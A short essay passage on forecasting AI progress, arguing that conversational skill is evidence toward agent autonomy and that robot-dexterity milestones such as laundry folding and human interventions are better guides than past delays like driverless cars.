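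In the weaker of the two Bayesian examples, the machine's success at conversation raised the probability of autonomy from 20% to 27%. Conversing well would be evidence against autonomy only if machines without autonomy were more likely to converse well than machines with it, and nobody has given a good reason to think they are. A direct test can show that a machine lacks autonomy today. But the same next-word training that produced good conversation also gave agents much of what they needed to use tools and write programs, so a forecaster in March 2025 had grounds to expect autonomy sooner. Within two years, agents were completing week-long software tasks.

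The link is weaker for robots. Even so, how long robots have taken to develop skilled hands is a poor guide to how much longer they will take. *Toward Better AI Milestones* cited driverless cars as a real-world problem on which progress had consistently fallen short, not long before Waymo's taxis became an everyday service in several American cities. Someone forecasting when robots will do laundry would learn more from how fast they fold mixed clothes, how often a person has to step in, and how both figures change in unfamiliar homes.
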